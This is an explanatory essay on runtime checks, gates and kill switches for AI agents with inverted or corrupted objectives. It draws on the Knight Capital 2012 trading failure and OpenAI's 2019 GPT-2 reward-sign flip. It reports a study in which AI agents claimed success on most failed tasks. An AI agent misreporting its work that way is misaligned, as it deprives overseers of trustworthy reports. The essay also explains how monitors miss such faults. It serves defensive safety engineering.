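# Runtime checks and kill switches for AI agents whose objectives have been silently inverted or corrupted

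## What an inverted objective is and what a runtime check can see

An automated system has an *inverted objective* when it works competently towards the opposite of what its builders intended. A tiny fault can cause this. Suppose a purchasing program collects ten quotes for the same part and orders from the cheapest supplier. It keeps the first quote as its provisional choice and replaces it whenever a later quote is lower. If the quotes run from £100 to £118 in steps of £2, the program pays £100. If someone editing the code then replaces "less than" with "greater than" in that comparison, the program pays £118. It still reads all ten quotes and places a valid order with a real supplier, and it raises no error because no step has failed.

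Once such a program is in use, its operators have two kinds of protection. *Runtime checks* test it while it operates, and *kill switches* stop it from acting further.

Whether a reversal goes unnoticed depends partly on luck. Many programmers would start the search from an infinitely high provisional price instead of from the first quote. The reversed comparison would then never succeed, the program would return no supplier, and somebody would notice the same morning.

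### Inverted, corrupted or merely broken

A system's *objective* is what its builders made or trained it to bring about, as written in its code, its instructions or its reward (the numerical score a learning system is trained to raise). An objective can be reversed, but it can also be *corrupted*, meaning that it keeps its direction but has lost a term, a stopping rule or its correct weighting. If the purchasing program stops adding delivery charges, it will often choose a supplier that only looks cheap. If it loses the line that marks an order as placed, it will correctly find the cheapest part again and again. An ordinary malfunction damages the system's ability to pursue its objective but leaves the objective unchanged, as when the program halts on a quote in euros.

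A wrong objective does more harm when the program pursuing it is competent. A program that picked one of the ten quotes at random would pay £109 on average, £9 too much. The reversed program, which picks the highest quote, overpays by £18 every time, and if the buyer invites more suppliers to quote, it will choose any new quote that is higher still.

AI researchers also distinguish aim from ability. They use the term *goal misgeneralization* when an agent keeps its skills in unfamiliar surroundings but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of an agent that still avoids obstacles competently but navigates to the wrong place. The paper argues that this may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, since a capable agent with a wrong goal can steer into arbitrarily bad states. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea beyond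 reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward, to learning systems of any kind. In these cases the system learns the wrong goal from a correctly written objective, whereas a flipped sign makes the written objective itself wrong. This difference matters a good deal when repairing the system, but much less when a check can use only the system's behaviour.

Because the agent still works competently, the usual warning, a crash, is also missing. A *silent fault* causes no crash and no error message that anyone is required to act on. In *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) reviewed 1,168 closed reports about Keras, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks, and found 77 reproducible bugs of this sort. In one, a user trained a small model to 100% accuracy, saved it, reloaded it immediately and found that the accuracy had dropped to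 50% without any warning. Tambon and colleagues point out that users in that position may well assume the mistake is in their own code.

The clause about a message "that anyone is required to act on" is needed because many silent faults do leave a line in a log. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that Wu built and runs. In one, a component could not find a file, switched to an unfiltered mode and logged the change, but nobody read the log entry for five days. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks, most of which kept passing during most of the incidents. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and in roughly 70% of cases a person discovered them by reading the output. This is one system, described by its owner, and its faults were mostly wrong paths, swallowed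 errors and invented text, not reversed aims. Still, a reversed aim would have been at least as hard for those tests to detect, since it need not break any of the functions they checked.

### What a check has to go on

A runtime check can read a system's actions, the state of the things it works on, and the results, but not the system's aim. Better instrumentation alone would not change this.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model behaviour as the product of two hidden parts. A reward function *R* scores outcomes, and a planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy π, the rule that says what to do in each situation. So *p*(*R*) = π. Now define a contrary planner, −*p*, which takes any reward function and acts as *p* would act on its opposite:

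(−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*)

Give this contrary planner the opposite reward and the two reversals cancel:

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

The same behaviour therefore fits both a reward function and its exact negative. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the two explanations are about equally simple in any reasonable programming language, so a preference for simple explanations does not show which is right. They write about inferring human preferences, but the algebra holds for any policy, including that of the purchasing program. Its £118 order could come from a program that seeks high prices and compares them correctly, or from one that seeks low prices and compares them backwards.

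Without choosing between those readings, a check can establish that £118 is not the lowest of the ten prices, provided that somebody has already decided that the buyer wants the lowest price. That decision has to come from outside the observed behaviour. A runtime check can therefore catch a wrong aim only through a consequence that somebody thought to limit or measure. A spending limit of £150 does not catch the reversed program, because £118 is below it.

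*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) concludes that it is infeasible to define universal oracles for silent bugs. An oracle is a rule that distinguishes correct output from incorrect output. Each kind of fault therefore needs its own test, which someone can write only if they have anticipated that kind of fault.

The check must also receive the right information. Ferrando works out the condition exactly in a paper on supervising AI agents, *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026): a check can give the correct answer on every run only if any two runs that look identical to it call for the same answer. Suppose the purchasing check receives only the amount paid. On Monday the market is dear and £118 is the lowest quote. On Tuesday £118 is the highest. The check receives the same number on both days, and no amount of cleverness in analysing it will separate a good purchase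 from a reversed one. It could refuse both to be safe, at the cost of Monday's perfectly good order. Passing it all ten quotes solves the problem. (A long run of purchases would leave a statistical trace as well, but that needs the other quotes too, or some outside price to compare with.)

Even a check that has all ten quotes can fail if it shares the program's fault. Suppose the program compares quotes using a function called "is better". To avoid duplicate code, the developer writing the check uses the same function to confirm that no other quote is better than the chosen one. If the sign inside that function is reversed, the check passes the £118 order every time. The operator needs an *independent signal*, a measure of how well the system serves its purpose that does not depend on the code, data or reward that may be faulty. A price list from a different supplier would do, or the finance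 department's record of what the part cost last year.

The system's own account of its work is the least independent signal. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared what AI agents said at the end of a task with the actual state of their environment. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps where the database shows what happened, agent designs that explicitly declare completion reported success in 75.8% of their failures. Having a second model judge the record did not solve the problem, because the judges treated longer and more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success.

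### Gates, monitors and ways of stopping

An *invariant* is a statement that should hold at every moment of correct operation. In a shop, the cash in the till should equal the opening float plus cash takings less cash paid out. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, apply a similar check to databases that AI agents consult. The number of records that meet a condition plus the number that fail it must equal the total. If the database ignores the condition without reporting an error, each answer looks plausible alone, but the numbers don't add up. The fault here is in the agent's tool, not its objective, but the check doesn't require knowing where the fault is.

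A *gate* is a runtime check that runs before an action takes effect and can refuse it, like the ticket barrier at a railway station. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives a gate three possible decisions: allow the action, block it, or substitute another. There are mathematical limits on which rules any gate can enforce. A *monitor*, like a smoke alarm, observes actions or results and raises an alert but does not refuse anything. Ferrando stresses that timing alone does not separate the two. A check that is notified of a payment before it goes out is still only a monitor if the payment does not wait for the check's decision.

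A refusal can be a *hard block*, which the operator cannot override, like the daily limit on a cash machine, or a *soft block*, a warning that the operator can dismiss, like an email program's reminder about a forgotten attachment. Banks use both terms, and they are defined in much this way in the *Final Notice* (2024) that the Prudential Regulation Authority, the British bank supervisor, issued to penalize Citigroup's London trading business. One reason to prefer a soft block is that the check itself may be wrong. The system that Dip and colleagues built withholds a result that breaks an exact invariant, but only attaches a warning to one that breaks a pattern learned from past data, since the pattern may be mistaken.

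Any check can err in two ways. A *false trip* stops correct operation, and a *missed fault* is a fault that no check stops. If a check scores each action and flags scores above a threshold, lowering the threshold generally reduces missed faults but increases false trips.

A *kill switch* is a manual or automatic mechanism that stops a system from acting further, such as an escalator's red button (manual) or the clip that cuts a treadmill's motor when the runner falls (automatic). European trading rules define the term legally in a chapter called *Resilience of Trading Systems*, which requires an investment firm to be able to withdraw any or all of its "unexecuted" orders immediately in an emergency. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or desk sent each order. ESMA (2017), the EU's securities regulator, is especially concerned with the case of an algorithm that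 "is not behaving as expected". Because the switch applies only to unexecuted orders, it does not undo completed trades.

A *circuit breaker* automatically and temporarily halts an activity when a measured quantity crosses a preset threshold. A household breaker cuts the current when it exceeds a safe level, and the current stays off until someone resets the breaker. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an American guide for investors, describes market-wide trading halts when a share index falls steeply enough within a day.

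### AI agents and the evidence from trading

An *AI agent* here means a language model connected to tools. The model produces text that names a tool and fills in its details, such as a payment of a given sum to a given account. Ordinary software around the model, often called the harness, carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then decides on its next step. The natural place for a gate that checks calls is between the model's output and the harness's execution of it. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, catalogued 177,436 such tools and estimated from downloads that tools that change something in the world, by editing files or sending money, grew from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026.

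Automated trading is an unusually good source of evidence on how checks and stop mechanisms behave when a fault gets through. The software trades real money at machine speed, so a fault quickly causes a measurable loss, and regulators publish findings of fact. The notice on Citigroup records that a trader meant to enter a basket of shares worth US$58 million but entered one worth US$444 billion, that US$1.4 billion of shares were sold on European exchanges, and that the trader cancelled the order about fifteen minutes after entering it. The cause was a typing error, not an inverted objective, but few accounts of AI faults include the amount, the delay and the state of each control as recorded by an outside authority. Wu's 22 reports are careful, but they come from the system's owner.

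The two fields are also beginning to overlap. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of trading systems built on language models, notes that conventional trading algorithms must already have order limits and kill functions. According to the OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), the Bank is looking into kill switches for AI trading agents.

A trade is easier to check than most of what agents do because it has a price and a quantity. A gate can compare the price with what others have just paid, an independent signal that takes almost no effort to get, and it can add up the quantities and cap the total. A reply to a customer or a change to a program has no market price, and counting replies reveals little about whether any of them should have been sent. Ray illustrates the difference with an assistant that handles both email and payments.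 Checking the rule "Never transfer more than a set sum to one recipient in a day" takes an addition and a comparison, but checking "Never email personal data to someone who is not on the approved list" requires a judgement about what the message contains, which can be wrong.

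## Knight Capital, 2012: a router that lost its stopping rule

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software kept trading for 212 small customer orders long after those orders were complete. Most of the trades looked ordinary individually. The fault was visible in their total, but Knight had no control that added them up.

Knight was a large, experienced firm that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The most reliable account of the failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, published its findings. Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

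### How the rule disappeared

The router, called SMARS, was the last of Knight's systems to handle an order before it reached the market. It received a "parent" order, say to buy 500 shares for a customer, and split it into "child" orders for different exchanges, depending on how many shares each had available. If one exchange supplied 200 shares and another 300, the parent order was complete and the router had to stop sending child orders.

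SMARS contained an old routine for this job called Power Peg. Originally, a function added up the shares as exchanges filled the child orders, and Power Peg stopped when the total reached the size of the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where it could still run. In 2005 Knight wanted the counting function for another purpose and moved it earlier in the router's sequence of steps, so Power Peg no longer received the count. Nobody retested Power Peg after the move, and the fault had no effect for seven years because nobody was using the routine.

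In 2012 Knight wrote new router code for the Retail Liquidity Program, a new New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders that was due to start on 1 August. Each order for the scheme carried a flag, a yes-or-no field that made SMARS use the new code. Knight reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg, which would have been safe if the new code had replaced the old code on every server, as Knight intended. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

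(Some accounts add a further silent fault. Both *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) and the second-hand history *The Knight Capital Disaster* blame an installation script that failed without an error message when it could not connect to a server. The SEC's findings mention no script.)

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid succession and never received the count that would have stopped it. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS.

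The 212 parent orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Each small order produced an average of almost 19,000 trades and 1.9 million shares. Knight ended up about $3.5 billion net long in 80 of the stocks, holding shares it had never intended to buy. It was about $3.15 billion net short in the other 74, having sold shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

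### Was the code built to lose money?

Many popular accounts describe an inverted objective. Henrico Dolfing (2019) calls Power Peg a test program that "bought high and sold low" to move prices in a laboratory. Digital AI Finance's teaching case, *Case 5*, describes its purpose as buying at the ask and selling at the bid. The ask is the lowest price any seller is currently offering, and the bid is the highest price any buyer is offering. The ask is normally higher, so a program that trades this way loses the difference each time it buys and then sells.

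Dolfing's only listed source is the SEC settlement, which contains no such claim. The SEC describes code that filled customers' orders but no longer had a way to stop.

The popular version is older than the SEC's findings. On the day of the failure, the market-data firm Nanex analysed the runaway program's trading and described rapid alternating purchases and sales in stocks such as Exelon. The next day the brokerage Themis Trading guessed, in *Thomas Goes Off the Rails* (2012), that Knight had somehow reversed the logic of its program, and said openly that this was a guess. In a later analysis, reposted by Durden, Nanex proposed that Knight had accidentally released its testing software into the live market. Nanex introduced this theory with the words "We believe", but the International Business Times described it more plainly as buying high and selling low. A year later, Business Insider's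 *Goldman Sachs' Massive Trading Error* repeated the theory as fact, two months before the SEC published its findings. Later writers seem to have taken the name Power Peg from the SEC and attached Nanex's theory to it.

Nanex may well have read the trades correctly but been wrong about the cause. Any router set to trade immediately will buy at the ask and sell at the bid. There were also more parent orders than stocks, so some stocks had at least two. If one was a runaway purchase and the other a runaway sale, the trades would look like the alternation Nanex saw.

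The positions that Knight held at the end are better evidence. A program that alternately buys and sells the same share loses a little on every pair of trades but accumulates few shares. Knight accumulated $6.65 billion of positions, as one would expect from purchases and sales that repeat without limit. Within the month, an outsider, the former Goldman Sachs technologist George Michaels, suggested in WatersTechnology's *What Went Wrong at Knight?* that the program was failing to register its fills. He compared it to the enchanted broom in *Fantasia* that cannot stop fetching water. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, which draws on insiders, describes Power Peg as an order that renewed itself at a fixed price until a running count of shares cancelled it. That account differs from the SEC's on some details (it reports ten servers, not eight), but both describe a routine that needed a count to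 stop.

Knight's router therefore had a corrupted objective rather than an inverted one. It still bought what customers had asked it to buy, and had lost only the rule for when to stop. A limit on positions suits the fault that the SEC describes. But a program with an inverted objective, which bought high and sold low in equal amounts, could have stayed within such a limit all morning while losing money on every pair of trades.

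### Why each control failed

The first warnings came at 8:01, before the faulty trading began at 9:30. Some customers had sent flagged orders for trading before the official open. As SMARS processed them, an internal system began emailing a group of Knight staff, and by 9:30 it had sent 97 messages that referred to SMARS and to an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, the staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the open. The fault still counts as silent in this report because nobody had to act on the messages.

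The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses if it had made the emails part of its normal monitoring. That is probably right, although a reader could have found the word "disabled" reassuring without knowing that nothing should have been calling Power Peg nine years after Knight stopped using it. A narrow automatic rule would have been more dependable than a reader. It would have treated any message that named a retired component as an alarm and held the affected orders until someone explained the message. The same rule would work for an AI agent's log if the operator keeps a list of the tools and instructions it has withdrawn.

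Knight also had controls against erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that matched customers' orders internally, but orders passed through all of these before reaching SMARS. The controls correctly passed the 212 parent orders, which were genuine. The error arose after these controls, and Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it.

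SMARS did apply one control to the child orders, a price cap. SMARS would not buy at more than 9.5% above the best available offer, or sell at more than 9.5% below the best available bid, measured when the parent order arrived. But the cap did not cover orders that Knight received before the open and meant for the opening auction, and the 212 orders were of that type. The cap would not have helped much anyway. The SEC counts 37 of the 154 stocks in which the price moved by more than 10% and Knight made over half the trades. In most of the others, a 9.5% cap would have blocked few trades. A price check tests each trade separately, and Knight's problem was the number of trades. Exchange halts stopped little of the trading for a similar reason, because they were triggered by sharp price moves and not by volume.

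The executions then went into an internal account, the 33 Account, which held, among other things, executions that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any parent order. These included the surplus purchases, so the account recorded the fault as it happened. The account had a $2 million limit on its gross position, the sum of long and short holdings, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could block an order. Because the account also held positions from other sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

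Senior staff saw the 33 Account growing when the market opened. They were watching PMON, Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, which displayed positions after trades had taken place. PMON didn't show account limits, so viewers had to remember that this account's limit was $2 million. It also had no automatic alerts, and in heavy trading like that morning's, its figures were late and inaccurate.

Knight knew how to build an automatic stop. According to the SEC, certain strategies in one of Knight's trading groups shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. SMARS had no equivalent, and Knight had no firm-wide capital limit that could block orders.

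### What a working check would have saved

Knight's long and short positions totaled $6.65 billion. If they grew evenly over 45 minutes, they grew by about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, an enforced limit of $2 million on the 33 Account would have tripped in about 0.8 seconds. Knight eventually lost about 7 cents per dollar of position, so at the same loss rate a $2 million position would have cost it roughly $140,000.

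A still earlier check was possible, using an invariant of order conservation: the shares traded for a parent order never exceed the shares that the parent asked for. As a gate, it needs four numbers. Let *Q* be the size of the parent, *F* the shares already filled, *P* the shares in child orders still waiting at exchanges, and *c* the size of the next child order. The gate releases the next child order only if

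*F* + *P* + *c* ≤ *Q*

The gate has to count waiting orders, because otherwise the router could send two child orders for the same last 100 shares and have both filled. (The SEC criticized Knight's position limits for a similar omission.) *F* must also come from a signal independent of Power Peg, because a gate that relied on Power Peg's own count would have failed along with it. The other part of Knight's system, which had registered that the parent orders were complete, could have supplied *F*.

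The average execution was for about 100 shares, and at an even pace each parent order received about seven executions a second. Five executions would fill a parent order for 500 shares, and the gate would block the sixth child order within the first second, before Knight bought any surplus shares. If the invariant ran only as a monitor, it would raise an alert at the first overfill, when Knight had already bought about 100 shares too many.

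These checks can be compared with a human response. According to a press report quoted on Slashdot, exchange officials telephoned Knight at about 9:35.

| Point at which trading could have stopped | Time after the open | Unwanted positions | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-conservation gate | Under 1 second | None | None |
| Enforced $2 million account limit | 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $140,000 |
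| The exchange's first call | 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| Actual stop | About 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The real pace was uneven. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, report that trading across the whole New York exchange was 12% above its recent average in the first minute, 116% above it by the third, and at its most extreme at 9:58. The account limit would therefore have taken longer than 0.8 seconds to trip, and about 40 seconds at a fiftieth of the average pace. The delay barely affects the loss, because the limit trips at $2 million however long the position takes to reach it. The figures for 9:35 depend more on the pace, and $51 million is probably too high.

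A limit on losses might have worked much less well than a limit on positions. Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, explains that Knight's buying pushed up the prices of many stocks and that the losses seem to have come when Knight sold the shares. While the buying continued, a program that valued those shares at the current market price could have shown a healthy position. Market prices are usually an independent signal, but not when the faulty system trades heavily enough to move them.

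A false trip would also do less harm under the invariant than under the account limit. Knight allowed the 33 Account $2 million, so some unmatched executions presumably turned up on normal days, and halting the whole firm at the first one would have been too drastic. The invariant would refuse a single child order, so at worst one customer would wait for a few shares while someone investigated.

The invariant also works for an AI agent wherever someone can count both what was requested and what the agent did. The purchasing program that loses the line marking an order as placed has the same fault as Knight's router. A gate that prevents the number of parts ordered from exceeding the number requested would stop that program at its second order. The gate would not stop the program with the reversed comparison, because that program buys the right number of parts from the wrong supplier.

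### Removing the good code

The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting its order router, SMARS, when the router itself malfunctioned, and no guidance for its technical staff on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The staff tried to find the fault while the router kept sending orders. Traders who spoke to Silver-Greenberg and colleagues had assumed that a firm like Knight could halt its trading with one command. David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed firm, said that even a delay of a minute or two would have surprised him.

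In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still held Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag that activated it, so more parent orders triggered it and the fault spread from one server to the other seven.

Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) objects to explanations that begin "if only they had", because people do what makes sense to them given what they know and want at the time. Knight had just introduced new software, trading had gone wrong on its first morning, and going back to the previous version was a sensible thing to try. The objection also applies to the table above, which can show which check would have limited the loss but doesn't explain why a competent firm had not built one.

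On the SEC's facts, automatically returning the router code to its previous version would have been the same mistake, made sooner. It would have helped only if it had also stopped the flagged orders, because the old code was dangerous only in combination with the new use of the flag. This is a problem for the common recommendation of automated rollback, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes among the controls it draws from the Knight case. *Everything but the Software* (2026), which treats Knight as a precedent for AI coding agents, emphasizes the old code and server state that the new program inherited. An operator who restores an agent's earlier instructions but leaves its newer tools and stored notes in place takes a similar risk. It is safer to stop the agent first and then decide what to restore.

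Accounts differ on how the trading ended. According to the report on Slashdot, the exchange called Knight several times before deciding to shut the firm off. *The Knight Capital Disaster* reports that Knight used its own kill switch at 10:15, whereas Henrico Dolfing writes that Knight's engineers shut down SMARS at 9:58.

### The cost after the stop

Knight still held all $6.65 billion of positions after the router was stopped, because those trades had already gone through. IEEE Spectrum's *"Technology Issue" Roils Stock Market* reported that exchanges cancelled the trades in only six stocks. Knight asked the SEC for relief from more of them and did not get it, according to the Lincoln Daily News (2012). Knight also could not keep the shares and wait for better prices because, as Henrico Dolfing points out, payment was due in three days and Knight did not have the money.

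So Knight had to sell what it had bought and buy back what it had sold, in a market that its own trading had distorted. Selling so many shares quickly would have pushed their prices down further, so Knight sold them to Goldman Sachs at a discount. On 2 August Knight Capital (2012) announced that it had traded out of the entire position at a pre-tax loss of about $440 million, more than its revenue for the previous quarter.

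In its third-quarter results, Knight Capital put the loss at $461.1 million including related costs, and wrote down its goodwill and other intangible assets by a further $143 million. It survived on $400 million from a group of investors, who received stock convertible into 73% of the company (Associated Press, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, 2012). Customers were also wary, and volume on one of its trading systems fell by 44% in August (Gandel, *Trading plummets at Knight Capital*, 2012). The SEC's $12 million penalty for breaking its rule on brokers' access to the market was small compared with these losses. In July 2013 Knight's parent company merged with Getco, one of the investors that had rescued it.

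Knight could at least pay to reverse its trades in the market, but an AI agent that has sent confidential files to the wrong people may have no way to undo the disclosure. A stop procedure therefore needs a record of completed actions and a plan for dealing with them, as well as a way to prevent further actions.

### Earlier incidents

Knight had already had more general warnings. In June 2002, according to WatersTechnology's *Knight Rises—and Falls*, one of its systems sent orders before the market opened to sell a stock at less than a sixth of its current price, and the stock briefly lost almost half its value. In October 2011, Knight used made-up data in a weekend disaster-recovery test. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still generating quotes from that data, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

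Knight responded by restricting that system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to a checklist. The SEC thought this much too narrow, because Knight had made the same accident harder to repeat but had not asked whether it could stop erroneous orders from any system, whatever the cause. Knight's formal review of controls in 2011 had a similar weakness. Staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, and did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. PMON could pass such a review because it displayed positions.

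When the SEC (2013) announced the settlement, Daniel Hawke, the head of its market abuse unit, said that brokers should ask of every component what would happen if it malfunctioned and what would limit the harm. Those questions lead to checks on consequences, which don't depend on predicting the cause. Knight could have required its router to buy no more shares than customers had ordered without foreseeing a reused flag or a missed server. However, the conservation invariant would not have caught the accident of October 2011, because the desk's quotes answered no customer order and there was no total to compare them with. A check would have had to compare their prices with the live market.

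## OpenAI's flipped reward sign and two faulty chatbot updates

Knight's router lost its stopping rule, but its direction didn't change. In 2019, OpenAI researchers accidentally inverted the objective of a language model they were training to write cheerful prose. A coding error flipped the sign of the reward, and by the end of the run the model wrote only sexually explicit text.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) briefly describe the error in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained a version of GPT-2, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, to continue passages of fiction in a "positive and happy" way. Human labellers read four continuations of each passage and picked the best. The researchers used these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score continuations as the labellers would. They then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2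 to write continuations that scored higher.

Labellers were instructed to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. That rule kept such text out when the reward sign was correct, but reversing the sign gave explicit text the highest reward.

### Two terms and four combinations of signs

Training did not use the reward model's score alone. For a passage *x* and a continuation *y*, the reward was

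*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y*|*x*) / ρ(*y*|*x*)]

The first term, *r*, is the learned preference score. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the original GPT-2. ρ is the probability GPT-2 gives the continuation, π is the probability the model in training gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If both models give the continuation the same probability, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and there is no penalty. If the model in training is twice as likely to write it as GPT-2 is, the penalty is about 0.69β.

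The drift penalty (usually called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence) exists because reward models are easy to fool. When Ziegler and colleagues removed it in an experiment with an automatic sentiment scorer, the model answered every passage with strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly", which the scorer rated 99.97% positive.

Each term can have the right or the wrong sign, which gives four cases:

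| Preference score | Drift term | What training rewards | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| +*r* | −β log(π/ρ) | Text that labellers like, close to normal writing | Cheerful, readable prose |
| +*r* | +β log(π/ρ) | Text that scores well, far from normal writing | High-scoring gibberish |
| −*r* | +β log(π/ρ) | Text that scores badly, far from normal writing | Low-scoring gibberish |
| −*r* | −β log(π/ρ) | Text that labellers dislike, close to normal writing | Fluent text of the worst kind |

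The last row describes what happened. When the drift term has the correct sign, the best possible model gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ × e^(*r*/β), a formula that Ziegler and colleagues use to measure how close their training came to the optimum. Reversing the preference score changes this to ρ × e^(−*r*/β). If β = 1 and the original model is equally likely to write a cheerful continuation scoring +2 and an obscene one scoring −2, the correctly trained model is e⁴ (about 55) times as likely to write the cheerful one as the obscene one. The reversed model favors the obscene one by the same ratio. Both formulas still include ρ, so a string of nonsense that GPT-2 would almost never have written remains almost impossible, however badly it scores.

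If the drift term has the wrong sign, nothing holds the model near ordinary language. A model that always writes one particular string earns β log(1/ρ), where ρ is the string's probability under the original model, so each tenfold drop in ρ adds 2.3β to the reward. The result is gibberish whether or not the preference score is also flipped, and anyone who looks at the output will see that the run has failed.

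There is a puzzle in the original wording. Ziegler and colleagues write that the bug "flipped the sign of the reward" and that it "also flipped the sign of the KL penalty". Read literally, with each term flipped once, that is the third row of the table, which should produce gibberish. Yet they also write that the model was "still regularizing towards natural language". The statements fit together if "the reward" means the whole of *R*. One flip then reversed both terms, and a second flip, inside the penalty, restored the penalty to its proper direction:

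−(*r* + β log(π/ρ)) = −*r* − β log(π/ρ)

Jai and Writer reach the same interpretation in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, the script of an animated video. They suggest that someone deleted a minus sign from a quantity that the program used in two places, but they call this plausible, not confirmed. OpenAI has not released the faulty code.

Signs in this formula are easy to get wrong. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a careful reproduction of the same OpenAI program, includes a worked example that adds the drift term to the score instead of subtracting it. The error is presumably only in the write-up, since the reproduction's learning curves closely matched OpenAI's. A programmer who copied the example would get the result in the second row of the table.

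### Why the training curves looked healthy

The reward is the most obvious number to monitor during such a run, but it could not reveal this error. Reinforcement learning raises whatever number the code calculates, so when training works, *R* rises just as steadily with the wrong sign as with the right one. Separately recorded values of *r* would have fallen, but only if the program recorded them before the flip.

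The other standard check, monitoring how far the model has drifted from the original, catches both kinds of gibberish but would also have missed the fluent inversion. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, practitioners monitor drift because very large drift usually means a bug. In their sentiment runs, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β automatically to hold the drift near a target, raising β by up to 2% a step when the model strayed too far. With the penalty working, that controller would have kept the drift near its target as usual. If the penalty had been reversed, a higher β would have rewarded the model more for drifting, and the drift would have risen sharply.

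In some runs, the researchers collected labels throughout training and retrained the reward model on them. If the faulty run was one of these, the extra labelling did not help either, because every correct judgement against an explicit passage made the reward model better at predicting what labellers disliked, and the reversed sign rewarded the language model for producing it.

### Three checks that could have tripped

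Ziegler and colleagues report that the model "quickly" learned to write only explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. Anyone reading a single sample would have caught the fault, but the researchers were asleep and discovered it only when the run had finished.

In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum discussion of the incident, one participant argued that a system trained from scratch on a reversed objective would probably just fail to learn, as had happened many times in the participant's own work. That is reasonable for a system that starts with no skills, but GPT-2 already wrote fluent English before the run began, and today's language models also acquire most of their skills before anyone applies a reward.

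A check using fixed examples with known answers could have caught the error before the first training step. At that point the model in training and the original are identical, so the drift term is zero and *R* is the preference score with whatever sign the code gives it. The check could run one cheerful and one obscene continuation through the actual reward calculation and block training unless the cheerful one scored higher. The faulty program would have failed this check. Testing the sign of the drift term would require a second comparison once the model has changed.

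The choice of independent scorer matters. Ziegler and colleagues had one available, the sentiment classifier from their gibberish experiment. But because they had trained it on Amazon product reviews, it might well have rated an enthusiastic sex scene as positive and missed the fault.

The labellers are the third possibility, since they were the people most likely to have seen the model's output overnight. Their judgements were an independent signal that did not pass through the flipped sign. Unfortunately, they had almost no way to report what they saw. The published procedure sent them four continuations and accepted one of four numbers in return. If all four were obscene, a labeller still had to pick the least bad, and the answer looked like any other. (Ziegler and colleagues mention "very low ratings", and an early version of the study did use a scale from 1 to 10, so the faulty run may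 have given labellers a little more to work with.)

One part of the procedure could have revealed the fault. To measure progress, the researchers regularly mixed two continuations from the original model with two from the model in training and recorded which model's text the labeller preferred. If the models were equally good, each would win half the time. Labellers often disagreed about sentiment, so a few losses by the model in training would mean little, but twenty in a row would happen by chance only about once in a million tries. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that labels typically came back in about 30 minutes. A monitor on this comparison could therefore have tripped about half an hour after the model became worse than the original, plus the time needed to collect twenty judgements. Because the researchers were asleep, the monitor would have had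 to stop the run itself, not just alert them.

### The Andon cord

Ziegler and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which would let any labeller stop a training run that was going wrong. They modelled it on the Andon cord that Toyota's assembly workers pull when they see a defect.

According to Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), pulling Toyota's own cord lights a lamp and quickly brings a supervisor, while the line continues to the next fixed position. The line stops there only if the problem remains unsolved. The delay gives the supervisor time to help and keeps the workstations synchronized if the line stops.

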